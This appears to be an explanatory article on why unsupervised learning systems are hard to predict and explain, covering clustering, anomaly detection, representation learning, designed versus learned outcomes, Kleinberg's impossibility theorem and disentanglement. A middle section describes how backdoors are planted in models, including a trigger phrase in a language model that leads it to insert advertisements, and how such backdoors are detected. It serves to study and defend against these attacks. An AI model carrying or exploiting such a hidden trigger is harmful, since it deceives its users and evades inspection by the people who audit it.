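# Predictability and explainability of unsupervised learning systems

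## How systems learn without labels

Unsupervised learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program finds structure in data that have no labels giving the right answer. Astronomers use it to group stars, and AI companies use it to build the language models behind chat assistants. Without labels, there is little to compare the results with, which makes it hard to predict what such a system will do and to explain why it did it.

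Supervised learning, the more familiar branch, starts from examples with the answers attached. *Unsupervised Learning* (James, 2013), a textbook chapter, describes the data as a table in which each row is one observation, with measured features X₁ to Xₚ and a response Y. The task is to predict Y from the features. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), an aerospace industry report on machine learning in aircraft, gives the example of past flight logs, each marked with whether a failure occurred. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions come close to those records. The quantity that training minimises or maximises is the training objective. Here it is the difference between the predicted and recorded answers, and minimising it is close to what an airline wants from the model.

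Without labels, the training objective has to come from the data. It measures some property of the data, and people hope that a system that scores well on it will also serve their purpose. Some researchers reserve the name "self-supervised learning" for methods that take their targets from the data, for example by hiding a word and predicting it. Those methods count as unsupervised here because they need no human labels.

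### Four kinds of unsupervised learning

**Clustering** sorts observations into groups that nobody defined beforehand. The best-known method, k-means, takes the number of groups k from the user and looks for k centres that lie as near as possible to the observations around them. Its objective is the sum of squared distances

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − c(xᵢ)‖²

where xᵢ is the list of measurements for observation i and c(xᵢ) is the centre nearest to it. Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, compared k-means with other clustering methods on 3,286 stars of the Milky Way, using up to 19 chemical abundances per star. The astronomers' purpose is to find stars with a common origin. One molecular cloud can produce hundreds of stars in a single burst, the stars later drift apart, and their chemistry may be the best remaining trace of where they formed. But the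 sum of squared distances contains no term for a birthplace. A tight group of chemically similar stars lowers it whether or not they formed together. The method also returns k groups for whatever k the user enters. Chang and colleagues considered every number from 2 to 30, and they note that earlier studies of the same star survey each arrived at a different number, while several concluded that nobody could cluster the data with confidence.

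**Anomaly detection** scores how unusual each observation is. Factories use it for inspection because defects are rare and varied, which makes it hard to collect labelled examples of them all. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined a simple detector called D2Neighbors on photographs of products such as bottles, pills and toothbrushes. The detector stores photographs of faultless items and computes the squared pixel-by-pixel distance from a new photograph to each of them. The score is a smoothed minimum of these distances, so it is low if the new photograph closely resembles at least one stored photograph and high if it resembles none. This method involves hardly any training, and the distance formula takes the place of a training objective. An engineer then picks a threshold above which an item counts as defective. Because the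 score measures distance from the stored photographs rather than defects themselves, a change in the lighting raises it, as does a crack in a bottle.

**Representation learning** turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, that other models can use. An old and simple method of this kind is principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few weighted sums that vary as much as possible across the data. James applies it to the 50 US states, using arrests for murder, assault and rape per 100,000 people and the percentage of people who live in urban areas. Because the method maximizes variance, and assault has a variance of about 6,945 while murder has one of about 19, the first weighted sum consists almost entirely of assault unless the variables are rescaled. If a researcher counted assaults per 100 people instead, assault would nearly vanish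 from that sum. James advises rescaling such variables first so that the summary doesn't depend on the choice of units.

Current representation learning mostly uses neural networks, which pass an input through layers of simple units with adjustable weights. One such network, CLIP, trains on images and their accompanying text, and its objective measures how well it pairs each image with its own text. Kauffmann and colleagues fed chest X-rays into PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, and trained a small classifier on the resulting numbers to separate COVID-19 cases from others. A doctor would want those numbers to reflect the state of the lungs. But the network can get better at pairing by using anything in the image that helps match it to its text, and some of that may lie outside the lungs.

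**Generative pretraining** is the first stage in building a large language model. Software cuts a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the text itself supplies the answer. The objective is the average, over all positions t, of

−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the total before averaging, and a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. A user of a chat assistant wants true answers and useful drafts. The objective measures agreement with what people happened to write. If a mistake is common in the training text, a model lowers its average loss by giving the mistake about the probability with which it occurs there.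 Companies usually follow pretraining with further training on human-written examples and human ratings. That later stage does involve supervision, but it starts from whatever pretraining left in the network.

### From a trained model to a working system

The X-ray classifier is a downstream model, meaning one that takes another model's representations or scores as its input. The factory's defect threshold is another, very small one. This approach is useful when labels are scarce. Kauffmann and colleagues had only 535 images from a COVID-19 collection to combine with 2,597 older chest scans, and a large network trained on so few examples would risk memorising them. A general-purpose representation lets the downstream model stay small. However, many downstream models can depend on one upstream model, and a flaw in its representation can pass into all of them.

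The representation or clusters that a system learns depend on the model and training method as well as the data. For example, if the observations form two long parallel strips close together, k-means with k = 2 will cut across both strips, because two compact halves give a smaller sum of squared distances than two long strips do. A method that starts by joining the nearest points will recover the strips from the same data. Inductive bias is the tendency of a model and its training method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. It matters a good deal in unsupervised learning, where many solutions can satisfy one objective.

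The data a system processes in use can also differ from the data on which developers trained or tested it, a difference called distribution shift. This can happen even when the data seem to improve. In one experiment with the factory photographs, Kauffmann and colleagues changed only the resizing routine, replacing a crude method with one that smooths jagged edges. The picture quality improved, but the share of defective items that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%.

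How much a shift hurts performance depends partly on the inductive bias. Squaring the pixel differences makes one large local difference count for more than many faint ones across the picture. When Kauffmann and colleagues instead used absolute differences, which give faint differences more weight, the new resizing routine did more damage. It did less damage to a version that gave large differences even more weight than squaring does. All of these versions stored the same faultless photographs, so the engineers could not have determined from those photographs which distance to choose.

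### Two meanings of "unsupervised"

The textbook chapter *Clustering* explains that the term "supervised" refers to the known outcomes in the training data, which supervise the creation of the prediction algorithm. "Unsupervised" means only that those outcomes are missing. A university course text, *Unsupervised learning*, adds that the learning is still guided, since it follows specific principles for organising the data. People choose those principles, along with the data and settings such as the number of clusters.

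In public debate, "unsupervised" can also suggest a machine that keeps learning in operation with no human supervising it. A 2016 trade-press article, Semiconductor Engineering's *What's Missing From Machine Learning*, mixes the two meanings in discussing machines that change after release. Achim Nohl of Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, told the magazine that a specification cannot predict what such a machine will do in the future, and he attributed this to "supervised versus unsupervised learning". But the difficulty he described comes from change after release, which can also happen when a system learns from labels. A mail filter that updates itself whenever a user marks a message as spam is learning from labels, probably with no engineer watching. The star clusters came from learning without labels, and researchers examined the results before drawing any conclusions.

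Developers decide separately whether to freeze a model, which means fixing its parameters when training ends, or let it keep learning in use. Redman and colleagues did not expect the first commercial aviation systems to keep learning in use. Most of the examples above involve frozen models. From here on, "unsupervised" means learning without labels unless stated otherwise.

### The missing check

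Supervised learning has a simple test. Developers set aside part of the labelled data before training, then compare the trained model's predictions on that part with the labels. Since the model wasn't trained on these examples, the share it gets right is a fair estimate of how accurate it will be on new data of the same kind. The estimate can fail under distribution shift, but anyone with the labels can reproduce it.

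James writes that in unsupervised learning there is "no way to check our work" because nobody knows the true answer. Meilă, Chen and colleagues (2024) point to an earlier difficulty in their lecture slides *Unsupervised Learning*. In clustering and similar tasks, formulating an error measure is part of the problem, whereas in speech recognition the measure is clear from the start.

James's sentence needs a qualification, because developers can hold out unlabelled data too. A company can measure a language model's next-token loss on text kept out of training, which shows whether the model learned patterns that carry over to new text or only memorised its training text. But this tests the training objective, so a low loss on unseen text doesn't show whether the model's answers are true.

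Clustering has similar substitutes, and Chang and colleagues describe two. The first measures stability by running the method many times on random subsamples and counting how often the same pairs of observations land in the same group. The second splits the data into two parts, which in the star study contained 2,628 and 658 stars. The analyst clusters each part separately, trains a classifier on the first part to predict a star's cluster, applies it to the second part, and compares its predictions with the clusters the method found there. Good agreement is evidence that the groups are more than an accident of one sample. It is much weaker evidence that the stars in a group share an origin, since groups of stars that resemble each other for some other reason could pass both tests. The split also can't always be used, because some methods provide no way to place a new observation in an existing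 result.

Developers of unsupervised models usually test them on a downstream task that has labels. The factory data set includes test photographs of defective items, with the defects marked, and classifiers based on D2Neighbors scores reached an F1 above 0.9 on five product categories. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects caught; 1 is perfect.) To test representations, developers commonly freeze the network, train a simple classifier on its output and score that classifier on held-out labelled images. Kauffmann and colleagues did this with CLIP and got 85.0% accuracy on eight classes of truck and 86.5% on sixteen classes of fish. An ordinary supervised network scored 86.2% on the same fish classes. Language model developers similarly test their models on exam questions with known answers.

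A score on a labelled task is real evidence about a representation learned without labels, and often the best available, but it measures performance only on that task. General-purpose representations are appealing because people can use them for purposes their developers never considered, and there may be no labelled test for those purposes when training ends. A score for recognising trucks is poor evidence of how well a representation will work on X-rays. Even for trucks, the score counts correct answers without showing which parts of the picture produced them.

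## What makes an outcome designed rather than merely learned

An engineer may know which parts of a picture a classifier relies on without knowing whether its developers intended this. To find out, she first needs to know what makes an outcome designed.

A designed outcome is behaviour that the developers stated they wanted and built the system to produce. They must state it before testing, because afterwards they can easily claim any welcome result as their intention. A developer who says she hopes a language model will write good poetry, but does nothing to bring that about, hasn't designed the poetry. An unexpected learned outcome is behaviour, whether useful, harmless or harmful, that a system acquires in training and that nobody had stated as a goal or forecast.

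### Wanted and foreseen

A behaviour can be wanted or unwanted, and either kind can be foreseen or unforeseen. People often merge these two distinctions by treating every surprise as a fault.

An engineer who installs the pixel-distance detector described above wants cracked bottles to get a high score, and she can work out from the formula that they will. If she chose the detector for that reason, the high scores are a designed outcome.

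Developers sometimes welcome behaviour they did not predict. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won its second game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that no human player would have made. DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win, but nobody had forecast that move.

Developers also foresee some behaviour that they don't want. Anyone who understands the next-token objective can predict that a language model will repeat mistakes that are common in its training text. These mistakes are a known side effect, so they are expected but not designed.

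The fourth combination is behaviour that nobody wanted or foresaw. SiliconANGLE (2019) reported that Amazon abandoned a recruitment program in 2017, after three years of development, because it kept favouring men. The training data was mostly résumés from the male-dominated computer industry. The program had learned to favour terms that men commonly use to describe themselves, even after its developers instructed it to ignore gender. Presumably nobody at Amazon expected this when the project began. Once the staff noticed the bias, they could forecast it, so the bias was then foreseen but still unwanted.

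The Amazon case shows that foresight depends on who is forecasting and when. It also depends on how the behaviour is described, since AlphaGo was designed to win but the move that helped it win was unexpected.

### Two systems with identical weights

Imagine an archivist and an art historian who each want software to sort the same public collection of scanned posters. The archivist wants posters with the same printed words to land together, so that she can trace a slogan from city to city. She picks an unsupervised network because she has read that such networks respond to printed text, and she writes her aim down. The historian wants posters in a similar visual style to land together, and he writes that down. By chance he picks the same network and runs the same code with the same settings and random starting numbers. His file is identical to hers in every weight, and both systems sort the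 posters by their words. (CLIP does respond strongly to text in images, as a later section describes.)

This is a designed outcome for the archivist, but an unexpected and unwanted learned outcome for the historian. An investigator with both files and unlimited time could run them on any image and trace every calculation inside them, but she would find the same things in both.

The argument has three premises:

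1. Whether an outcome was designed depends on what the developers stated and did before testing.
2. Inspecting a trained model reveals only its behaviour and the mechanism that produces it.
3. Developers with different stated intentions can end up with the same model.

Inspecting the weights cannot by itself settle whether an outcome was designed. The archivist and the historian have the same weights, so any rule that uses only what inspection reveals must give the same answer for both. But the right answer to "did the developer design this?" is yes for her and no for him.

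The word "designed" would have little use if we rejected premise 1 and applied it to any behaviour that lowers the training loss, because it would then cover the historian's result and might cover the bias in Amazon's program. A better objection to premise 1 is that people want many things they never write down. The historian may not have thought to write "ignore the words", and nobody can list every cue in advance (a later section discusses the limits of written requirements). But this makes inspection even less adequate, because unwritten wishes are no easier to find in the weights than written ones.

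Identical weights are common in practice because companies with different aims often download the same published network. Premise 3 may still look far-fetched, since two training runs normally start from different random numbers and end with different weights, but one possible pair with identical weights is enough for the argument.

### Whether deliberate design leaves traces

Premise 2 is harder to defend. A mechanic can usually tell a drilled hole from a rust hole without asking what anyone intended, and deliberate design might leave similarly recognizable marks in a network.

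Researchers have tested this with backdoors, also called trojans. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a trigger, such as a small coloured patch on a road sign. To plant one, an attacker typically adds the patch to some training images and changes their labels. The attacker designed the resulting behaviour, but the customer who receives the model does not expect it.

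*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report on a US intelligence research programme in which a test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, and challenged other teams to tell which were which. Planting a trojan left traces in the model. When the test team planted one in an already trained model, the weights moved only a little from their starting point, which in some ways made the change easier to find. In one round with language models, a trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". The phrase appeared so often in the altered model's training data that the model would complete it after the first word.

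That trace came from a clumsy method, which the test team replaced once they noticed it. In the newer version, a fixed phrase still triggered the behavior, but the model answered the question correctly and then drifted into an advertisement for an invented product, worded differently each time. Statistical analysis of the weights worked best on small models when the investigators had reference models to compare with, and it was much less effective on large ones.

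A second difficulty is that ordinary training produces similar marks. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans" and distinguish them from injected ones by how they got into the model, a historical criterion like the one in premise 1. They examined an image model that nobody had tampered with, trained on over a million satellite photographs. Its error rate on military facilities was markedly different for pictures taken between 8 and 9 o'clock. They had searched many time windows for the largest difference, which exaggerates the effect, but the search alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 14 standard errors. An attacker who knew of such a pattern could use it as a ready-made trigger.

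*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most known kinds of injected backdoor have natural counterparts. In one comparison, the natural trigger covered about 22 by 22 pixels, roughly a fifth of the area of the injected one, which made it easier to exploit.

In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) tried to distinguish natural backdoors from injected ones. They show a clean bird classifier that mistakes 78% of hummingbirds for juncos when someone pastes a 25-by-25-pixel patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak into the corner of the picture. In one round of the trojan-finding competition, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors hardly distinguishable from injected ones. Scanning for larger triggers increased the number of false alarms. Injected patches in that round ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels, and a leading scanner that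 allowed for the largest of them wrongly flagged more than 400 of the clean models.

Their remedy starts from the internal features that separate two classes, such as hummingbirds and juncos. They classify a trigger as natural if it works through those same features, as the beak does, and as injected if it works through others, as a purple polygon would. This removed 78% to 100% of the scanner's false alarms but led to up to 30% more missed backdoors. The method needs clean labelled examples of every class. It also assumes that attackers choose triggers that don't resemble the target class. If an attacker deliberately trained a model to respond to a junco's beak, the method would probably classify that trigger as natural.

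So traces exist, and investigators can use them. How much they prove depends on a comparison, which Bayes' rule makes explicit:

odds of design after inspection = odds before × P(findings | designed) / P(findings | not designed)

Suppose that a memorised phrase is ten times as likely in a tampered model as in a clean one. An investigator who started with even odds and finds the phrase should then think tampering ten times as likely as not. That ratio comes from knowledge of how attackers work and what ordinary training tends to produce, which she can't get by inspecting the model. For the two poster networks the ratio is one, so inspection doesn't change the odds. Premise 2 therefore needs a small amendment. Inspection shows behaviour and mechanism, but inferring anyone's intention from them also requires outside knowledge. The conclusion still holds because it was only about inspection.

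The distinction can matter in practice, even though a misread road sign is equally dangerous whether the backdoor was injected or natural. Liu and colleagues argue that users should reject a model with an injected backdoor as malicious but can keep using one with natural backdoors if they take precautions. They also found injected backdoors easier to repair than natural ones.

### Planted patterns and natural ones

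In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) examine the training data rather than the model. They study supervised learning on images, and ask whether a defender with the whole training set can identify the images that an attacker altered. Earlier defences mostly treated such images as outliers. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that the attacker's trigger is another feature of the data, and that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a defender cannot distinguish it from the features that were already there.

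They support this with two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels alone. Models trained on the altered dataset shifted towards predicting "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. A cat in a hat is a plausible photograph with a correct label, so it is unclear why a detector should flag it. In the other example, they left the training set unchanged and found that adding a tennis ball to a test picture pushed the model towards the class "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had the same effect on models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

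These examples don't prove the claim, but they are persuasive because each existing defence relies on an assumption that an attacker can break. Some defences assume that altered images form a separate group in the network's internal representation. Others assume that the trigger is small, which isn't true of the hat. Still others assume that altered images don't help the model on clean ones, which can be false when the attacker leaves the labels correct.

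Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. To define strength, they first measure a model's margin on an image, meaning its score for the labelled class minus its highest score for any other class. Let g(k) be the average margin on images with a given feature when the training set contains exactly k other images with that feature. The strength of the feature is

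s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is the gain from one more example. One more photograph of a rare dog breed helps a model a good deal with that breed, while one more photograph containing grass helps very little. If p training images contain the trigger and each training run uses a random fraction α of the data, the assumption is that

s_trigger(αp) ≥ δ + s_other(αp)

for some positive δ and every other feature that occurs in p images. The reasoning is that a successful attack takes the margin from low to high as altered images enter the training set, so the strength must be large somewhere along the way. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's own, and a defender would have no reason to prefer flagging the attacker's.

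The detector estimates strength without knowing the trigger. For each of eight experimental setups on CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random subsets, usually half the data, and estimated how including each training image affected the margin on every other image. The altered images should then form a group whose members strongly support one another. The researchers prove that if δ is large enough compared with the error of these estimates, the group with the highest total support is exactly the altered set. Finding that group exactly takes too long, so they used an approximate search, which the proof doesn't cover. They then removed the 10% of images with the highest scores (20% in one setup) and trained a new model on the rest.

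The method worked well. The attackers had altered between 1.5% and 10% of the images. Without any defence, models got 86% to 87% of ordinary test images right, but only 11% to 76% of the same images with the trigger added. The removal raised accuracy on images with the trigger to between 83% and 85% in all eight setups and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. A rival method, inverse self-paced learning, did slightly better on images with the trigger in six setups, but reached only 71% in one of the other two.

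One setup raises a doubt about using the method in practice. With 5% of the images altered, half of the training set already contained so many altered images that adding more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero and the assumption failed. The researchers fixed this by training on 30% of the data at a time. They could tell something was wrong because they knew which images they had altered, which a real defender wouldn't know.

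Even a perfect version of this detector would identify the strongest feature regardless of who put it there. If a photographer who liked cats in hats had innocently contributed enough pictures to make the hat the strongest feature, the detector would flag her pictures too. The assumption makes detection possible because it lets a defender test for a feature's strength, which can be measured, instead of its origin. Some planted behaviour cannot be detected even this way. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supervised classifier can contain a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, in some cases even when the tester has the full model and its training data.

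The experimenters in all these studies could check whether a detector was right because they had a record of what they had planted. The same is true of the audits of models with planted aims described in a later section. Outside the laboratory, the nearest equivalent is a dated document in which developers state what they want from a system and why they chose its data and training method. Such a document can be false or incomplete, but it is direct evidence about what they intended.

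### What changes when there are no labels

The argument holds for every learned system, because none of its three premises involves labels. The backdoor experiments, however, all come from work on systems trained with labels or on language models with further training. Labels do supply part of the missing record, because they specify before training which answers somebody wanted. When a red square makes a classifier call a horse a dog, the label "horse" is enough to show that something has gone wrong. But labels give only the answer and leave out the cue, as with the cats in hats, which were all labeled correctly.

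Unsupervised learning lacks even this partial statement. No poster in the archivist's collection has a label specifying whether to sort it by words or by style. The detection methods above also depend on labels. Liu and colleagues' method needs labelled examples of each class, and the margin that Khaddaj and colleagues measure requires a labelled class for every image. An investigator could instead measure a feature's effect on an unsupervised loss, but this would show how much the feature helps with the training objective, and printed words helped the archivist's network and the historian's equally.

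Unexpected results can also be the goal of unsupervised learning. A bank that trains a loan classifier on past decisions would rather have no surprises, but astronomers who cluster stars hope to find groups that nobody has described before, so they can't list the right groups in advance. They can still specify beforehand a property that a good group should have, such as stars that formed in the same place, and look for independent evidence of it afterwards. A group supported by such evidence is a learned outcome that they didn't predict but that meets a criterion they set.

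When training ends, often nobody has a preference about whether the network should have a particular behaviour. The publisher of a general-purpose image network may have no view on whether it should respond to printed text. A company that sorts scanned receipts will be glad if it does, while one that sorts street photographs by weather will not. Both companies use the same weights, so the publisher's stated purpose cannot settle whether the behaviour is part of either company's design. Each company would have to write down what it wants before it tests the network.

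## Why the objective and the data leave the result open

Even if a company writes down what it wants from a network, training may not produce it, because many different networks can score equally well on the same objective with the same data. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, when the evidence fits more than one answer.

### Four points and two groupings

In a small example, an analyst runs k-means with k = 2 on four observations with two measurements each: (0,0), (0,2), (3,0) and (3,2). On a graph, they are the corners of a rectangle three units wide and two units high. The algorithm starts from two centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats these two steps until the groups no longer change.

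Suppose the starting centres are the two bottom corners. The left-hand points join one centre and the right-hand points join the other, and the centres move to (0,1) and (3,1). Every point is now 1 unit from its centre, so the sum of squared distances is 4 × 1² = 4. No point is nearer to the other centre, so the algorithm stops.

If the starting centres are the two left corners instead, the algorithm separates the top from the bottom. The centres move to (1.5,0) and (1.5,2), every point is 1.5 units from its centre, and the error is 4 × 1.5² = 9. The algorithm stops here too, because every point is 2.5 units from the other centre. Four of the six possible pairs of starting corners lead to the left-right split, and two lead to the top-bottom split.

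Analysts usually run k-means from many starting positions and keep the result with the lowest error, which here is the left-right split. But the errors depend on the units. Suppose the vertical measurement is a weight, and someone records it in half-kilograms instead of kilograms. The objects are the same, but the rectangle is now four units high. The error of the left-right split rises to 16, while that of the top-bottom split stays at 9, so analysts would now keep the top-bottom split.

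Rescaling the measurements to equal variance, which James recommends for principal component analysis, doesn't help in this case because it turns the rectangle into a square, where the two splits have exactly the same error. The analyst's result then depends on the starting centres, which are often random.

An analyst can't choose the number of clusters just by minimising the error either, because that would put every point in its own cluster. In the original units, the lowest possible error is 13 with one cluster, 4 with two, 2 with three and 0 with four.

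### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Perhaps k-means is just a poor method, and a better one would need fewer arbitrary choices. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, showed that there is a limit to this. He considered any rule that takes the distances between points and returns a grouping, and set three conditions for it:

1. Scale invariance: multiplying all the distances by the same positive number doesn't change the grouping.
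2. Richness: for every possible grouping of the points, there are some distances for which the rule returns it.
3. Consistency: if the distances within clusters shrink or stay the same, and those between clusters grow or stay the same, the grouping doesn't change.

Each condition sounds reasonable, but no rule satisfies all three. (The change from kilograms to half-kilograms doesn't violate the first, because it stretched only the vertical distances.)

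A short proof uses two extreme groupings. By richness, some distances d₁ make the rule put every point in its own cluster, and other distances d₂ make it put all the points together. Multiplying d₂ by a large enough number λ makes every distance in λd₂ exceed the corresponding one in d₁. By scale invariance, the rule still puts all the points together. But moving every pair of points in d₁ further apart also gives λd₂. All of those pairs were in different clusters, so by consistency the rule must keep every point in its own cluster. With at least two points, these groupings differ, and the rule can't return both for the same distances.

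A clustering method can satisfy any two of the conditions. For example, the method that joins the nearest points first needs a rule for when to stop. If it stops when k clusters remain, it violates richness. If it stops at a fixed distance, such as 5 units, it violates scale invariance. If it stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance in the data, it violates consistency, because moving two distant clusters further apart raises the threshold and can merge other clusters that were separate.

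One reply is to fix the number of clusters, k, in advance and require richness only for groupings with k clusters. The proof then fails because its two extreme groupings contain different numbers of clusters, and the method that joins the nearest points meets all three conditions. However, someone has to choose k, and the earlier studies of the Milky Way stars each arrived at a different number.

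In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David argue that Kleinberg's impossibility result comes largely from his formalism, and that consistency is too strong a requirement. Suppose six tight clusters are moved apart until they form three widely separated pairs. No distance within a cluster has grown, and none between clusters has shrunk, so consistency requires the rule to keep returning six clusters. But three clusters would now describe the data better, even though the original grouping is as good as it was before.

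"Measures of Clustering Quality: A Working Set of Axioms for Clustering" states conditions for a measure that scores groupings, instead of for a rule that picks one. Consistency then requires only that a grouping's score never falls when points in the same cluster move closer together and points in different clusters move further apart. The scores of other groupings may rise by more. The paper proves that the conditions are compatible by giving a measure that meets all of them. This measure picks one representative from each cluster and compares each remaining point's distance to the nearest representative with its distance to the second nearest.

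This reply shows that the idea of a good clustering isn't contradictory, but several measures meet the conditions. One, called the weakest link, divides the longest step needed to get from point to point within a cluster by the shortest distance between clusters, so lower values are better. For the four corners in kilograms, it is 2/3 for the left-right split and 3/2 for the top-bottom split. In half-kilograms, it is 4/3 and 3/4, so the better grouping changes, as it did with k-means. Ackerman and Ben-David's conditions don't determine which units or measure an analyst should use.

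### Factors that the data cannot separate

Representation learning has a similar problem, which more data does not remove. Suppose a program draws pictures of a disc from two hidden numbers, z₁ for its size and z₂ for its brightness. A representation of these pictures is "disentangled" if changing one hidden number changes only one number in the representation. Researchers wanted such representations because people could interpret them easily, and because they expected other models to learn from them with fewer examples.

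Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled observations alone. A simple case shows why. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and define

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

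The variables u and v are the coordinates of the point (z₁, z₂) after a 45-degree rotation of the axes. The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the point's distance from the origin. Rotation doesn't change that distance, so u and v are also independent standard normal variables.

A second program has controls u and v. It computes z₁ = (u − v)/√2 and z₂ = (u + v)/√2, then draws the disc the first program would draw for those values. Both programs produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so no one can tell from the pictures, however many there are, which program drew them. But increasing u by 1 changes both size and brightness, each by about 0.71. A representation that separates size from brightness is therefore disentangled relative to the first program's controls but entangled relative to the second's.

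The frequencies of the pictures contain no information about whether size and brightness are the real factors. People may feel that they are, and they may be right, but they base this on their experience of objects and lamps.

The theorem isn't limited to bell curves. It covers any two or more independent factors whose joint density is the product p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). For any such factors there are infinitely many reversible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, while almost everywhere

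∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j

so that every new factor depends on every old one. The proof constructs these functions. It converts each factor separately into a standard normal variable, rotates the results so that they all mix, and converts them back.

This rules out a method that works for every possible source of data. A method could still work on ordinary pictures if its inductive bias favoured the factors that people care about. To test whether existing methods had such a bias, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven collections of synthetic pictures whose true factors they knew. All six methods were versions of the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each picture into a few numbers and redraw the picture from them. Each method added a different term to the objective, meant to encourage disentanglement. The team ran each method at six strengths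 of this term, with 50 random seeds for each strength. A seed is a number that determines the random choices in training.

The researchers then scored the models on six measures of disentanglement. On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in the scores. The objective and the strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the seed. In many cases, a model with a good seed and a poor setting scored higher than one with a poor seed and a good setting.

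Developers normally can't identify the good runs, because scoring disentanglement requires knowing the true factors. The researchers tried substitutes that need no labels, such as how accurately a model reproduces its input pictures, and found no clear relationship with disentanglement. They also tried reusing settings that had scored best with one seed. With a new seed but the same data set and measure, such a setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9% when the measure changed as well.

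The experiment used only simple pictures and one network architecture, and other settings might have done better. But it is good evidence that the inductive biases of these six methods were too weak to make up for the missing information. The extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures don't always identify the same representations as disentangled, so even a developer who knew the true factors would have to choose a measure.

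### Extra information that restores a unique answer

The main response to this problem is identifiability theory, which studies when data and assumptions together allow only one answer. Factors are identifiable if every model that fits the data recovers the same ones, apart from trivial differences such as their order or sign.

Independent component analysis can recover sources from linear mixtures if the sources are independent and don't follow a bell curve. For example, it can separate two voices recorded by two microphones, each of which picks up a weighted sum of both. To see why, consider two independent numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1, which fill a square. After a 45-degree rotation they fill a diamond, where a large value of one coordinate forces the other to be near zero. The rotated coordinates are therefore not independent, and the method can reject them. This works only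 if we assume that the mixing is linear. If it may be nonlinear, some function can map the square onto itself while mixing its coordinates, and Locatello and colleagues' theorem applies again.

Time order can also help. Suppose that the disc pictures are frames of a film in which size changes slowly and brightness flickers. Say that size has a correlation of 0.9 with its own value one frame earlier, brightness has a correlation of 0.1 with its own earlier value, and neither is related to the other. The correlation between u in one frame and v in the frame before is then

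(0.1 − 0.9)/2 = −0.4

A method that looks for factors unrelated both within a frame and between successive frames will therefore reject u and v. It will also reject every other rotation except those by multiples of 90 degrees, which only swap the factors or reverse their signs. But if size and brightness changed equally slowly, the correlation would be zero and u and v would again fit as well as the true factors.

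Interventions can also help distinguish between the representations. If someone turns down the lamp without touching the disc, z₂ changes alone, while u and v both change. This favours the representation in which only one number changed, provided that the intervention affected only one factor. Pairs of pictures known to share a factor, such as the same disc under two lamps, can help in a similar way. Locatello and colleagues recommend research on all of these settings and single out time order because of recent proofs for nonlinear mixtures.

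None of this contradicts their theorem, which covers separate observations without such information. But a representation described as "learned without supervision" may have depended on a good deal of help from people, who chose to film the disc or grouped its pictures. The assumptions behind these methods also have to be true, and nobody can confirm them from unordered pictures alone. A unique answer is also not always the one a developer wanted. If the factors in a street video are the daylight and the traffic, a method that recovers both perfectly does not help someone who wanted to sort the buildings by age.

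### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Training can leave important behaviour open even when the data have labels. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) found this in a study of mostly supervised systems. It calls a training procedure underspecified if the procedure can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind.

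One of the paper's examples is a standard epidemic model in which the number of infected people initially grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average duration of infection. Early case counts determine only this difference, not β and D separately. The growth rate is 0.3 per day if β = 1.3 per day and D = 1 day, and also if β = 0.35 per day and D = 20 days. Both pairs of values fit the early counts equally well, but about 3% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 58% with the second. A program that fits the model to early data will return one pair or the other depending on where its search begins.

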